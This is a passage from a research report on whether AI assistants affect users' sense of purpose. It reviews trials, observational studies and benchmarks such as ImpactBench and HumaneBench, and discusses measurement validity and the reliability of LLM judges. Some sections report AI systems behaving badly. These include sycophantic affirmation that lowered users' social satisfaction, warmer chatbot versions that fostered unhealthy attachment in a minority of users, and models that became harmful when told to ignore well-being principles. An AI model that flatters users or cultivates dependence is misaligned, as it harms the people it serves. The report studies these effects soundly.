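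The company can avoid most of this dispute by claiming only that more users of B than of A reach each level of the scale. That claim requires the levels to be in the right order, but it doesn't require the scores to be quantities. Michell's criticism still applies to statements such as "B increases purpose by 4 per cent", and to adding a purpose score to a revenue figure in a formula used to decide which version to release. Reliability coefficients are also less secure than they look, because they come from classical test theory, and Borsboom and Mellenbergh concede that Michell's arguments are relevant to that theory.

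### Validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers took up these ideas through work on fairness, where Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied construct reliability and construct validity to computational systems. According to Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, they showed that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than what their names suggest. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, proposed testing AI systems for underlying constructs instead of single tasks. They warned against simply giving models questionnaires written for people, because reversing the order of the questions can change a model's answers substantially. The company should therefore be wary of saving money by having a language model fill in the purpose questionnaire as an imaginary user.

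Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. For purpose, the background concept would be everything people mean by the word, the systematised concept would be an explicit definition such as "the sense of having core goals and a direction", the instrument would be a questionnaire, and the last level would be the scores. This division separates arguments about what to measure from arguments about how to measure it, so users and philosophers can join the first without knowing statistics. It partly answers Alexandrova and Haybron's complaint, provided that people actually discuss what to measure. Wallach and colleagues also insist that validity be re-examined whenever an instrument is used in a new context. Evidence about the presence scale from American students in 2006 is therefore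 a starting point for a trial with users of an assistant, but cannot replace evidence from those users.

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, often fail to meet the standards that critics set for purpose scores. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4 per cent presented evidence of construct validity. Of the articles, 78.2 per cent defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. The reviewers agreed only moderately with one another, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so these percentages are less precise than they look.

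*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's method to test 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Some benchmarks used an LLM judge, a language model that grades the responses. Whether two benchmarks both used one was a better predictor of how similar their rankings were than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. The presence scale showed the same pattern.

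BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, includes a question about a man and a woman who go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A developer who relied on BBQ could therefore report progress on bias after improving only the model's reasoning.

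High agreement between judges would not reveal such a mistake. Caban describes an airline-booking benchmark in which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks, and any number of judges could have agreed on those passes. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that averages hide such problems and that developers should publish the individual questions, responses and scores. Outsiders would need users' answers to each item, shared with consent and without names, to check whether B had raised felt purpose or only agreement with the one statement that mentions "direction".

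## Causal effects found in trials of AI use

Even a perfectly valid purpose score doesn't show how much the AI system affected the user's sense of purpose. If users of version B average 5.1 on the company's 7-point scale, B may have raised that average a lot, had no effect on it, or lowered it.

Statisticians define the effect of B with potential outcomes. Let Y_B be the score a user would have after three months with version B, Y_A the score after three months with version A, and Y₀ the score after three months with neither. The effect of B on that user, compared with A, is

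Y_B − Y_A

Nobody can observe this difference, because the user lives through those three months only once. One of the two scores is always counterfactual, meaning it belongs to events that didn't happen. But the average effect over many users is the average of Y_B minus the average of Y_A. If the company assigns versions at random, it can get a fair estimate of the first average from the users who got B and of the second from the users who got A.

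The change in users' scores since they started is no substitute. In the autumn of 2024, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly gave 486 American students either Flourish, an app built around an AI well-being chatbot, or a place on a waiting list. An eight-item questionnaire about flourishing, with totals from 8 to 56, gave these averages:

| | Start | Six weeks later | Change |
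|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish app | 44.59 | 44.92 | +0.33 |
| Waiting list | 44.97 | 44.34 | −0.63 |

The app's users gained only 0.33 points, but students without the app lost 0.63 points as the term went on, so the estimated effect is 0.33 + 0.63 = 0.96 points, or about 0.15 SD. Looking only at users' scores would understate the app's benefit here, but in other cases it could overstate it. For example, if scores rise by two points in spring among students without an app and by only one point among its users, the app's estimated effect is a loss of one point.

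### Three different comparisons

A university deciding whether to give students an app needs to compare AI with no AI. A company choosing between two versions needs to compare those versions. Engineers who want to know what to change need a trial that turns one behaviour up or down and keeps everything else the same. A result from one of these comparisons can't stand in for another, because

Y_B − Y_A = (Y_B − Y₀) − (Y_A − Y₀)

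If, compared with no assistant, version A lowers users' sense of purpose by 0.10 SD and version B lowers it by 0.05 SD, then B is 0.05 SD better than A but still worse than no assistant. A company that compares only its own versions could release a better one every quarter without learning whether any of them benefits users.

People assigned to a "no AI" control group may still use another chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found that 33 per cent of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Suppose an assistant raises purpose by 0.10 SD in those who use it, 90 per cent of the treatment group use it, and 40 per cent of the control group use something equivalent. The trial will then find a difference of 0.10 × (0.9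 − 0.4) = 0.05 SD. This is a fair estimate of the effect of offering the assistant when other chatbots are available, but only half the effect of using it.

### Trials of AI against no AI

Cachia and colleagues asked the students with the app to use it at least two days a week, and 43 per cent said they did so throughout. The researchers kept all students in their assigned groups, whether or not they used the app, because dropping those who didn't would have left a more motivated group than the waiting list. After six weeks, students with the app reported positive mood 0.33 SD higher than those on the waiting list. They also did better over time on loneliness, belonging, resilience, mindfulness and flourishing, but not on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress.

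These gains are tentative. The difference in positive mood at six weeks has a p-value of 0.002, but the researchers' main test was whether the two groups diverged over time. On that test, all six p-values lie between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for the eight main outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, and none of the six meets that either. For flourishing, the p-value implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.29 SD. Students on the waiting list had no substitute activity, so part of the benefit may come from feeling supported or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find, as Cachia and colleagues concede. Two of the six authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and holds shares in it.

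Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games as a control. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who thought of the chatbot as more humanlike also said that it had affected their relationships more. But the researchers did not assign anybody to think of it that way, so this link may come from existing differences between participants.

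### Trials of one version or behaviour against another

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76 per cent of the people who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 60 per cent of the control group. On a score combining ten mood and well-being questionnaires, people who had received personal advice were 0.09 lower than the control group immediately after the conversation and 0.02 lower at the follow-up, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Well-being at the follow-up was therefore about the same whether people had received personal advice or chatted about hobbies. Since everybody talked to an AI system, the trial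 can't show whether either conversation was better than none.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for five days. The chatbot either remembered earlier conversations, had a summary of the user's survey answers, or had neither. Personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. But how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly over time, and these changes had little to do with personalisation. Without the third group, the researchers might have credited the changes to the chatbot's memory. They attribute them to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but they didn't randomise exposure. Everyone had five conversations and also answered the same questions five times.

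In 2025, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT, by text or with one of two voices, for personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The researchers measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, no group went without a chatbot. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier at the end, but they chose how much to use it, and lonely people have more reason to use it often.

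Kirk and colleagues came closest to varying a single behaviour. They computed a steering vector for Llama-3.1-70B, an open model. Adding this pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity makes it more likely to seek a relationship with the user. They added or subtracted the vector at up to full strength to produce five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. Participants in the main trial had a conversation of five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

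People rated the warmer versions 5 points out of 100 more likeable than the colder ones, and felt 6 points sadder when the week's conversations with them ended. Most of these responses peaked at half a dose, so results for one setting do not scale up to the next. Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, showed no difference (−0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05), and the difference in social health was 0.04 SD (−0.02 to 0.10). There were signs of harm to a minority, however. The researchers estimated that for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one, one additional person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

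The same trial shows why a comparison between two uses of AI is hard to interpret. People assigned to talk about their feelings ended up with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than those assigned to debate British politics. The difference could mean that talking about feelings did harm or that debating politics helped. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one such session and then no further conversations for a month. Compared with them, the people who debated politics for a month were better off by 0.09 SD, and those who talked about their feelings were about the same. This suggests that debating politics helped, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

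The most worrying result comes from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a trial that randomly gave 1,364 Americans an AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the affirming AI felt better after conversations than users of the neutral one, but they were less satisfied with their social interactions outside the trial, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale (0.20 SD). They spent as much time with other people as before. If the four groups were about equally large, the confidence interval for the difference in satisfaction runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.35 SD, so the effect could be trivial or substantial. The researchers preregistered satisfaction with social interactions,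 but only as an exploratory outcome.

### Hardly anybody measured purpose

| Trial | People and duration | Comparison | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students, 6 weeks | App or waiting list | Mood, loneliness, belonging, flourishing (one of eight items on purpose and meaning) |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people, 21 days | Replika or word games | Loneliness, social health |
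| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 adults, one conversation, follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or hobbies | Following advice, combined well-being score |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 people, 5 days | Personalised or not | Closeness, reliance, self-disclosure, regret |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, 4 weeks | Text or voice, type of conversation | Loneliness, socialising, dependence |
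| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 adults, 4 weeks | Warmer or colder model | Attachment, emotional and social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 adults, 3 weeks | Affirming, neutral, challenging or no AI | Seeking advice, social satisfaction |

Only one of these seven trials clearly includes a question about purpose or meaning in its main outcomes. In the Flourish trial, students rated the statement "I lead a purposeful and meaningful life", but the published result is for the total of all eight items. If the effect was the same on every item, the app raised answers to this one by 0.12 points on its 7-point scale. But students may have improved only on other items, such as having supportive relationships. The team has published its data, so this may be easy to check. Luettgau and colleagues used questions from Britain's Office for National Statistics, whose standard set of four includes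 one on whether the things people do are worthwhile, but their main analysis merges everything into the combined score.

*Structured AI dialogues can increase happiness and meaning in life*, a 2025 preprint by Schöne and colleagues, reports an experiment that focused on meaning, judging by its title. Cachia and colleagues describe its gains as short-term because Schöne's team measured them only once, in the laboratory. Cheerful music can also raise meaning scores, so an increase straight after a pleasant conversation is weak evidence of how a person will feel a month later.

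So these trials give the company almost no evidence on how AI systems affect purpose, because their surveys left out the questions needed to measure it. Large trials using self-reports got usable answers, some of them precise, about loneliness, mood and attachment, which are just as subjective as purpose. Five more survey questions would have produced comparable results for meaning. The trials therefore don't show that attempts to measure effects on purpose fail, or that an assistant that improves mood also gives people a sense of direction.

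None of the seven trials took place in a workplace. This gap is especially important because many people get much of their purpose from work, and AI may change which tasks are left for them. A company that introduces an assistant one department at a time could randomise the order and ask employees, before and after, whether their work feels meaningful. Job satisfaction would be a poor substitute for that question, because an assistant could affect satisfaction and meaning differently. An assistant that takes over a nurse's paperwork might improve both, while one that writes all of a journalist's articles might make the job easier but pointless.

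### Studies without a control group

*Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users of Ash, a mental health chatbot, for four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and users also reported better sleep, better relationships and more days on which they left home. The gains ranged from 0.14 to 0.26 SD (all p < 0.001). Three of the four authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

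The p-values show that the users' scores really changed, but not why. People tend to download a mental health app when they feel unusually bad, and many would have recovered anyway. If these users' normal life satisfaction was 5.5 and they signed up during a dip to 5.0, the whole gain could be a return to normal. The study included people who joined between January and June, so for users in the northern hemisphere the days were mostly getting longer and warmer, which may help explain why they went out more. It also included only people who answered both surveys, which left out anyone who found the app useless and deleted it in the first week. Half of those included had used the app on 19 or more of the 28 days.

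One of the measures would still be useful in a trial of purpose. Users rated the statement "I have special abilities that others do not" to check whether the chatbot was inflating their opinions of themselves, and the average stayed the same. Alongside a purpose score, a question like this could help the company find users who have acquired a false mission, if it looks at the highest individual answers as well as the average.

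Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up more intensive or more intimate use had lower well-being at the second survey, even after adjustment for well-being at the first. They also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted statistically for much of the association. The researchers suggest that chatbots displace human company. But they measured in-person contact, recent chatbot use and final well-being in the second survey, so somebody who became depressed between the surveys might have stopped seeing friends and turned to the chatbot as a result.

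The six well-being items come from a questionnaire that has a section on meaning and purpose, but none is from that section. The great advantage of observational studies is that they can cover a year, much longer than any of the trials lasted. They can identify outcomes that deserve a trial, such as time spent with friends, but the company can't use them to determine what its assistant caused.

### Why users' own estimates are not effects

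MIT Media Lab's *State of AI & Human Flourishing 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,025 Americans in which 79 per cent said AI had a positive overall influence on their life, 64 per cent said the same about work, and only about 4 per cent reported a negative influence. These answers are good evidence of how people regard AI, but they would measure its effects only if each respondent knew how their life would have gone without it, and nobody can observe that outcome (Y₀).

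Luettgau and colleagues' trial shows how such judgements can mislead. At the follow-up, they asked participants whether the advice they had followed had made them feel better. People who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a 5-point scale than those who had not, whether they had received personal advice or only discussed hobbies. In both groups, those who followed advice also improved more on the well-being score. Perhaps following any advice helps, or people who are ready to change their lives both follow advice and feel better. The participants could not tell which explanation was right, and anyone relying on a survey of satisfied users would have attributed the whole improvement to the AI.

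Users can also miss real benefits. After six weeks with Flourish, 58 per cent of the students who described the experience mentioned an improvement in overall well-being, although their flourishing scores had hardly changed. Most of the estimated benefit on that questionnaire was an avoided decline, which users can't feel. A user who says the app helped may well be right, but they can't compare their life with the one they would have had on the waiting list.

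Nobody could notice a small effect in any case. A difference of 0.05 SD is about 0.05 points on the company's scale, far less than a person's answers vary from week to week. The company can still learn from users' explanations of what they liked or what bothered them, and it should read those explanations for signs of harm, but it has to compare randomised groups to estimate the effect.

### "No effect" and "too imprecise to tell"

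Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect on social health, and Kirk and colleagues found none on emotional health. These results differ greatly in how strongly they support the conclusion that there is no meaningful effect. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may also be compatible with a large one. To find out, we have to compare the confidence interval with the smallest effect that would matter, chosen in advance.

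Suppose the company decides that it can ignore differences of less than 0.10 SD in either direction. Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health, from −0.05 to 0.05, lies inside that range. The company can conclude that making this model warmer or colder had no average effect on emotional health large enough to matter to it over four weeks. The interval for social health reaches 0.10, so a benefit at the limit is still possible.

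With 183 people in two groups of similar size, the confidence interval around a difference in Guingrich and Graziano's trial would extend roughly 0.2 to 0.3 SD on each side, depending on how well people's first answers predict their later ones. Even if the two groups had exactly the same average result, the chatbot could have done more harm than the affirming AI did in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, or as much good as Flourish seemed to do. The trial makes very large effects unlikely but doesn't answer the company's question.

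Whether an interval is narrow enough depends on the decision. If a company cares about differences of 0.02 SD because it has hundreds of millions of users, even Kirk and colleagues' trial is too imprecise. A narrow interval also applies only to what the researchers measured and compared. Their estimate for emotional health averages over two warmer and two colder versions, so a benefit at half a dose and a harm at a full dose could cancel out. The estimate also does not cover purpose, for which the interval is still very wide.

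### Dropout, short follow-up and model updates

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start of a trial, but dropout can undo this. In the Flourish trial, 74 per cent of students with the app and 70 per cent of those on the waiting list answered the last survey. Although these rates are similar, students may have left the two groups for different reasons. Suppose that students left the waiting list at random, but that those who left the app group were the ones the app hadn't helped, and would have scored 0.3 SD lower than those who stayed. Including them would lower the app group's average by 0.26 × 0.3 ≈ 0.08 SD and halve the effect on flourishing.

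Other trials lost fewer people. About 95 per cent of Luettgau and colleagues' participants came back, and 91 per cent of those who started Kirk and colleagues' conversations finished the month, with no sign that dropout differed between versions. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed one of the five daily sessions, so their results cover only people who attended all five. Among Character.AI users, 63 per cent did not answer the second survey, mostly because they had left the recruitment platform. Participants with higher well-being at the start were less likely to come back. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 to 4.41 between the surveys, but part of that fall must be due to the change in who answered. The researchers adjusted their models for such differences, but could adjust only for those they had measured.

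Paying participants reduces dropout but makes their use of the assistant less natural. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour for scheduled conversations on topics from a list, whereas ordinary users open an assistant when they want something and stop when it bores them. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), an overview of research on long-term use, adds that people may behave differently when they know researchers are reading their conversations, and that only some people are willing to take part. A company that randomly assigns its existing users to different versions of an assistant avoids the artificial schedule, but it still needs their consent to ask about their lives.

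None of the seven trials lasted longer than six weeks, but effects on purpose might take months to appear. Somebody who trains as a teacher with an assistant's encouragement could be miserable in the first term but find the next ten years worthwhile. Other effects fade with time. The warmer versions of Kirk and colleagues' model were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. The small drop in well-being after personal advice had disappeared two to three weeks later. A trial that stops after a week would overestimate effects like these and miss the slow ones, unless early signs can predict them.

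The longer a trial runs, the more likely the AI system is to change during it. Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had altered its models or rules during their study. If an update arrives halfway through a randomised trial, the comparison is still fair, but it estimates the effect of a mixture of old and new versions that no future user will get. Without a control group, researchers cannot separate the update's effect from the effects of anything else that happened around the same time. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends fixing the model version. To do this, Luettgau and colleagues used one dated release of GPT-4o, and Kirk and colleagues ran an open model themselves.

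If a company fixes the version for a trial, it may have withdrawn version B by the time it knows how B affects people over a year. Trials of a behaviour should stay useful for longer than trials of a version. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on the same scale as their own model and found that the typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as theirs at 0.28 of a dose. Later models can be rated on that scale too. Applying the trial's results to them still assumes that relationship-seeking behaviour affects people in the same way whichever model it comes from, and the model in the trial, Llama-3.1-70B, was much smaller than the leading systems even at the time.

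### Effects on people who do not use the system

The notation Y_B also relies on the unstated assumption that a user's score depends only on the version that user gets. Suppose B persuades a lonely man to join a choir, and some of the other singers use version A. If his company also gives them a little more purpose, A's average rises and the trial underestimates B's effect. The trial also misses any benefit to singers who use neither version.

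Harm can spread in the same way. Zhang and colleagues point out that when somebody turns from family and friends to an AI companion, the family and friends also lose company and support. The researchers did not survey them, so this remains a reasonable hypothesis. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that the loss can occur even if people spend as much time together, because users of the affirming AI saw other people as much as before but enjoyed it less. A husband who finds his wife less understanding than his chatbot may be worse company for her, but a trial that measures only users would not detect any effect on her sense of purpose.

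To measure such effects, the company can randomise whole households, teams or schools instead of individuals, and survey members who don't use the assistant. This requires more participants because people in the same household or team tend to resemble one another. It also works only if most of the spillover stays within each household, team or school. If AI makes translators so productive that employers everywhere hire fewer of them, translators in the control group lose work too. Purpose scores then fall by the same amount in both groups, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal the drop.

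## Behaviour scores as proxies

A trial that follows thousands of users for three months is expensive, and the company may replace the tested version before the results arrive. Many developers and researchers therefore use a behaviour score, a rating of what a model says in test conversations, as a proxy for its effect on users. A company can produce a score overnight, before anyone outside the company has used the model, and can test every version in the same situations. It can also test how a new model responds to a suicidal teenager without exposing a real teenager to it.

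### How ImpactBench scores a model

In October 2026, MIT and several partner universities released ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. One of their examples, a learner choosing between two courses, shows how it works:

1. Experts propose a construct, such as support for people's own decisions, or the team takes one from an existing benchmark.
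2. A language model turns the construct into metrics, each describing a behaviour that somebody could observe in a conversation, and researchers check them. One such behaviour is inviting the user to weigh the options. The 460 positive metrics describe desirable behaviour and the 349 negative ones describe harmful behaviour.
3. A second model writes three scenarios for each metric, each in a teenage and an adult version. In this one, the learner asks the assistant to choose between a design course and a programming course.
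4. A third model plays the learner for up to six turns. It reacts to what the assistant says, but it also makes certain moves at fixed points, such as mentioning an enrolment deadline in the third turn.
5. An LLM judge reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. If the assistant compares the courses itself but never invites the learner to weigh them, the answer is no.
6. A program turns the verdicts into passes and failures and averages them. A model passes a positive metric if the behaviour occurred and a negative one if it did not.

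Testing ten models on six scenarios for each of 809 metrics produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7 per cent of the positive tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1 per cent of the negative ones. Ordinary users probably encounter the harmful behaviours less often, because these are stress tests in which experts thought the simulated user applied significant or extreme pressure in 71 per cent of the conversations they sampled.

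Scoring whole conversations catches failures that scoring single answers would miss. In one test, a simulated user was deciding whether to move cities for a better job. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, first offered a framework for comparing the options. When the user grew frustrated and demanded an answer, it replied, "Turn down this offer." It later said it had been too certain, so a judge who read only the last response would have missed the failure.

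The benchmark puts purpose in a category called "Agency & Purpose", where models passed 56.0 per cent of positive tests and 43.9 per cent of negative ones. Of the 14 categories, only learning and environmental information had lower positive pass rates. One positive metric for agency measures whether the model encourages users to reflect on their own reasoning, and a negative one measures whether it avoids "making value judgments on the user's behalf". Both concern who makes a decision, but a person can make every decision alone and still have no direction in life. An earlier workshop at MIT Media Lab listed "Sense of Purpose" as a separate dimension, covering the pursuit of meaningful goals. A company interested in purpose should read the individual metrics before relying on the category's name.

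### Rankings depend on the weights

The overall score depends on how much each test counts. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues calculated it in two ways, which give these pass rates for avoiding harmful behaviour:

| Model | Each conversation counts equally | Each benchmark counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
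| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |

If each conversation counts equally, a Stanford list of chatbot harms makes up almost a third of the score, because it supplies 109 of the 349 negative metrics. If each benchmark counts equally, those 109 metrics count as much as the single negative metric from another source. Neither weighting reflects how much the behaviours matter to users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recommend looking at results for individual metrics and benchmarks. GLM-5.2, for instance, came ninth of ten on desirable behaviour overall but first on one benchmark of support for creativity.

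### How far to trust the judge

Two people who classify conversations by tossing coins will agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 if two raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each read 100 conversations and disagree about 16 of them.

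| How often each rater sees the behaviour | Both see it | Neither sees it | Agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 50 conversations | 42 | 42 | 84% | 50% | 0.68 |
| In 90 conversations | 82 | 2 | 84% | 82% | 0.11 |

In the second row, chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The raters agree on 84 per cent of the conversations, but a judge who said yes to 90 of them at random would do nearly as well.

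In ImpactBench, the judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83.3 per cent of cases, with a κ of 0.667, which implies chance agreement of about 50 per cent. But only 36 of the 162 conversations the experts reviewed had more than one reviewer. If the 83.3 per cent was calculated from those 36, as the word "majority" suggests, its 95 per cent confidence interval is about 68 to 92 per cent.

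The experts often disagreed with one another too. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement like κ that allows for any number of raters, was 0.54 for whether a model suggested breaks from the conversation, but only 0.12 for whether it helped a learner step by step instead of doing the work. No judge can agree closely with experts who disagree this much. The problem may be how step-by-step help was defined, since some reviewers pointed out that giving step-by-step instructions is different from supporting a learner's reasoning.

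The judge was also not fully consistent. When it assessed 240 conversations three times each, it gave the same verdict every time for 82.5 per cent of them. Random errors of this kind largely cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a consistent preference for one model's style would not. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, was also one of the ten models under test and came second on both kinds of metric when each conversation counted equally. Luna's rank may be accurate, but the result would be more convincing if the judge came from a company with no model in the comparison.

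Caban proposes minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha that increase with the stakes: 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether to release a system. These values are partly conventions, but a κ of 0.667 would put the ImpactBench judge at about the lowest cut-off.

High agreement would not make the conversations realistic. Caban cites a study by Seshadri and colleagues that compared simulated customers with real people in four countries. The simulated customers were more polite and asked more questions than the real people. An AI agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

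### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced an earlier benchmark, developed mainly at the technology company Gloo. It has 1,229 questions on seven dimensions of flourishing, including Meaning and Purpose. About 155 of the questions on meaning come from a standard philosophy test for language models and have a correct answer. One asks what morality requires according to Kant. About 60 more ask for advice. In one, someone who has long looked for a purpose without success asks whether they have none.

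An LLM judge playing an expert on meaning grades the advice by answering 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. A response can earn at most 32.5 points, which the researchers rescale to 100. A response that promotes harmful behaviour loses 100 points, which reduces its score to zero. One that deepens the user's "sense of meaning, direction, or purpose" earns one point, or about 3 out of 100 after rescaling. The judge has to guess whether a response would do this, because no user is involved.

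A model's score for meaning is the geometric mean of three parts:

meaning score = ∛(O × S × T)

O is the percentage of correct answers on the philosophy test, S is the average grade for advice about meaning, and T is the average grade the meaning judge gives to relevant answers on other topics, such as money. The overall score is the geometric mean of all seven dimensions. A geometric mean penalises imbalance more than an ordinary average does.

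| Model | O | S | T | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68 | 60 | 69 | 66 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35 | 62 | 60 | 51 |

GPT-4o mini's advice about meaning got a slightly higher grade than o3's, but its final score is 15 points lower. If it had matched o3 only on the philosophy test, it would have scored 63. Most of the gap therefore comes from knowledge of academic philosophy, which may have little to do with helping people find purpose.

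The 28 models in the first round averaged 56 for meaning, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 67. The highest overall score was o3's 72, well short of the target of 90, which Hilliard and colleagues admit is somewhat arbitrary. They ran each model only once, with single questions instead of conversations, and had not yet compared the judges' grades with those of human experts.

A later version, in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (2026), scores responses from a Christian perspective. It finds that models often avoid reasoning informed by faith and seldom ground their answers in Scripture or a transcendent purpose. A Christian user might want such answers and an atheist might not, so the same response can deserve a different score from each. This version at least makes clear whose idea of a good life it applies. A general score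 for meaning also depends on somebody's idea of one, but users may not notice.

### HumaneBench

HumaneBench, by the group Building Humane Technology, tests whether models respect eight principles, including enabling meaningful choices, enhancing people's capabilities and prioritising long-term well-being. Purpose is not one of the eight. According to Built In, a technology news site, the group tested 15 models on 800 scenarios. Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests chatbot impact on well-being* reports that many models scored higher when told to put humane principles first, but most became harmful when told to disregard them. Only four kept their safeguards under such pressure.

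A behaviour score measures a model together with its instructions. If a company builds a companion app on a high-scoring model and tells the model to keep users talking, the published score may be a poor guide to the app's behaviour.

ImpactBench adapts metrics from the Flourishing AI Benchmark and HumaneBench. The ten models it tested showed 80.1 per cent of the desirable behaviours drawn from the first and 64.4 per cent of those drawn from the second. A company could report only the higher figure without misstating any result.

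### From a model's behaviour to a user's life

Even if every expert agreed with the judge, this would show only that the assistant invited the learner to weigh the two courses. The learner might ignore the invitation, or follow it and feel no more sense of direction a year later. For some people, a higher score could even go with a worse outcome. Someone who has agonised over the two courses for months might gain more from a plain recommendation.

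Archiwaranguprok and colleagues call ImpactBench's metrics behavioural proxies. They state that passing a test of support for agency does not show that users become more autonomous, and they leave the link with users' outcomes to future research. The public website for MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans* is less careful, saying that ImpactBench "measures whether AI enhances or undermines human flourishing". Hilliard and colleagues say that finding out whether people flourish when they follow a model's advice would take a long-term study. Neither team has shown that users of higher-scoring models end up with more purpose.

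Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests such research might find that behaviour scores give useful warning of unhealthy attachment but are a poor guide to emotional health. A benchmark that penalises pet names and declarations of affection would probably have scored the trial's warmer and colder versions of the AI very differently, yet users' average emotional health was the same with both. A minority of users did form an unhealthy attachment to the warmer versions.

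### What medicine learned about surrogates

Medical researchers have the same problem when the outcome that matters takes years to appear. They often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out when a surrogate can stand in for the true outcome. Suppose the company wants to use people's sense of autonomy after a week as a surrogate for their purpose after a year. Prentice's conditions, usually stated as four, then become:

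1. The version of the assistant affects autonomy after a week.
2. The version affects purpose after a year.
3. Autonomy after a week predicts purpose after a year.
4. Among people with the same autonomy after a week, the version makes no further difference to purpose after a year.

The fourth condition is the demanding one. It means that the assistant's whole effect on purpose shows up in autonomy:

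P(purpose | autonomy, version) = P(purpose | autonomy)

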